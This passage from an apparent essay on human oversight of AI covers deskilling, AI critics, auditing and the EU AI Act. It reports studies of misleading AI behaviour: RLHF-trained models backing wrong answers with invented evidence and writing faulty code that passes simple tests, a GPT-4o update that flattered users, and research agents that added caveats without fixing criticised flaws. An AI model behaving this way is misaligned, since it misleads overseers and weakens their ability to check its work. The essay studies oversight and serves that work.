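The premise is much more likely to hold in open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help. The people who wrote those papers then graded its two manuscripts as conference reviewers would, and clearly rejected both. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed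 in nearly all the same ways when given one of the questions. The reviewers knew an AI had written the manuscripts and may have preferred their own approaches, but Kirgis and colleagues considered the poor quality unambiguous.

Results on freelance work are similar. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI's version of a paid project, such as an animation or an architectural drawing, with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5's work was at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects. The best agent at the benchmark's launch reached 2.5%.

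A person is still a good fallback for most of these projects, but a poor one for a growing minority. If an organisation doesn't update its list of tasks to hand back to people, it will keep handing back some that the model now does better than they do.

### Whether people keep the skill to take over

Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automating routine cases leaves people with the hardest ones and takes away the practice that prepared them for those. If a model handles 99% of cases, someone who used to handle 1,000 a year now handles ten.

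Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

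The study wasn't randomized, and critics proposed other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The patients examined without AI in that period may also have differed from the earlier patients. The study's figures give these doubts some support, because doctors who used the AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also less than before it arrived. Loss of skill could explain some of that drop, but so could a change in patients or workload. Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done thousands of examinations to lose much skill.

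There is better evidence that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those who asked the AI to explain concepts generally did better than those who had it write the code, so the effect depends on how people use the tool. A quiz right after one session is weak evidence about effects over a career, but the result could matter for oversight because future overseers will have to learn the skills they need to check AI's work.

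Even a modest loss of accuracy matters a great deal for oversight. If the overseer in the invented example drops from 80% to 70% accuracy on both kinds of case, taking over a case outside the zone raises accuracy by 10 points instead of 20, and taking over an ordinary case lowers it by 25 points instead of 15. The break-even ratio then rises from 6.75 to 22.5 if a tenth of cases are outside the zone, and from 74 to almost 250 if 1% are.

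Regular practice without the AI is the obvious remedy. The US aviation regulator made a similar recommendation in 2013, encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Such practice means deliberately giving some cases to people who are slower or less accurate than the AI, which will be harder to justify where the AI is as far ahead as MAI-DxO.

### Answers trained to win approval

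Developers have often trained language models by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. If the raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, this training rewards whichever answers convince them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could judge a model's work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People had three to ten minutes to judge either answers to questions about long passages or programs written to solve a problem. After the training, they approved more of the model's answers, but the answers were no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people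 tried.

It is doubtful how far this carries over to commercial models. In a 2025 review of the paper's code, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued that much of the effect may come from bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. The models were also small by current standards.

But a related failure occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited this behaviour.

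Developers have since relied more on rewards that software can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. These rewards have driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, as Newsroom America notes, and they remove the incentive to win a rater's approval. They are harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and the only reward available in those cases is often based on someone's impression of the answer. Approval is therefore most likely to shape the outputs that overseers are least able to check.

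Warnings can go wrong in the same way. The research agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues had instructions to send their drafts for AI review. When the reviews criticised the design of the research, the agents added caveats and carried on. This shows that a model can respond to criticism with a caveat without fixing the problem, though it doesn't show approval shaping a model, because nobody had trained the agents on these reviews. A model rewarded for sounding cautious could learn to attach such caveats everywhere, and the overseer could then no longer use them to tell which results to doubt.

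### Help that doesn't depend on someone noticing

An overseer can ask another model to look for faults in an answer, though critics of oversight by exception tend to imagine a person checking it alone. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise code. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also invented problems, but people working with it invented fewer than it did alone.

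In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), OpenAI reported that its engineers changed their code in response to just over half of an AI reviewer's comments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Those who read two AIs arguing opposite sides were 10% more accurate than those who consulted a single AI. An AI critic seems to help most when it gives people a specific point they can check themselves.

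The results from the 2026 research agents are more mixed. Their AI reviewers raised many of the faults that human experts later found, and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. An overseer who had read those reviews would have known to step in. However, the experiment included no good papers, so it can't show whether the reviewers would have rejected those too. Hong found a bias in the other direction, with models preferring their own output to better human work. Before relying on an AI critic, an overseer needs to know how often it objects to good work as well as how often it catches bad work.

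Another approach is to ask for work in a form that is easy to check. A mathematician who asks a model for a proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs, can have a small program verify every step, however strange the argument. The mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but that statement may be one line out of thousands.

Tests do something similar for software, though less completely. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of several software projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests, and would have rejected about half. Some of their objections concerned style or fit with the rest of the code, which tests seldom cover. Passing the tests therefore narrows what a reviewer has to look for, but doesn't replace the review.

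When automatic checks are inadequate, experts can examine a random sample of the work in depth. This works even on errors that look normal, because the experts don't have to notice anything unusual beforehand. But it can miss failures on rare kinds of task. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are of a kind on which it fails 40% of the time. A random sample of 100 outputs has a one-in-three chance of including one of those failures. If the overseer knows to sample that kind separately, five outputs of that kind have a 92% chance of including a failure (1 − 0.6⁵).

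In-depth auditing takes a lot of expert time. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, because each review took days from an expert on that exact question. Auditing can still be worthwhile when a task recurs, since one audit then covers many later outputs. At Epoch, Hong and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart in one try. They dropped that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it.

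Audits also provide the evidence for limits set in advance, like the list of roads and weather conditions in which a driverless car may operate. By OpenAI's figures, if its researchers delegated 100 tasks of monitoring training runs and 100 of writing serving code, agents would complete 104 unaided and fall short on 96. If they delegated only the monitoring, agents would complete 79 and fall short on 21. That restriction would avoid 78% of the failures and give up 24% of the successes, without anyone having to recognise a bad output.

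A limit like this has to change as models improve. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents finished 23% unaided in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes notes that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the rise may not all reflect improvement. Still, a limit set in March would probably have been too strict by October. It might also have been too lenient for some tasks if an update had introduced new failures.

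### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or form part of a medical device. A general-purpose model doesn't count as high-risk just because it could be used in these ways, but a system built on one can be high-risk.

The main duty falls on the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to match its risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable overseers to:

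- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support.

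These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

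Article 14 covers much of what oversight by exception needs, including the power to overrule the system and an understanding of where it fails. It also calls for awareness of automation bias, but this is a weak defence, since physicians in the ChatGPT trial followed wrong advice even after a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The article sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch and no maximum for the share of right answers they may change to wrong ones. A provider could measure both shares by planting errors in ordinary work at a realistic rate, but at one error per 250 outputs, a test with 100 errors would need about 25,000 outputs.
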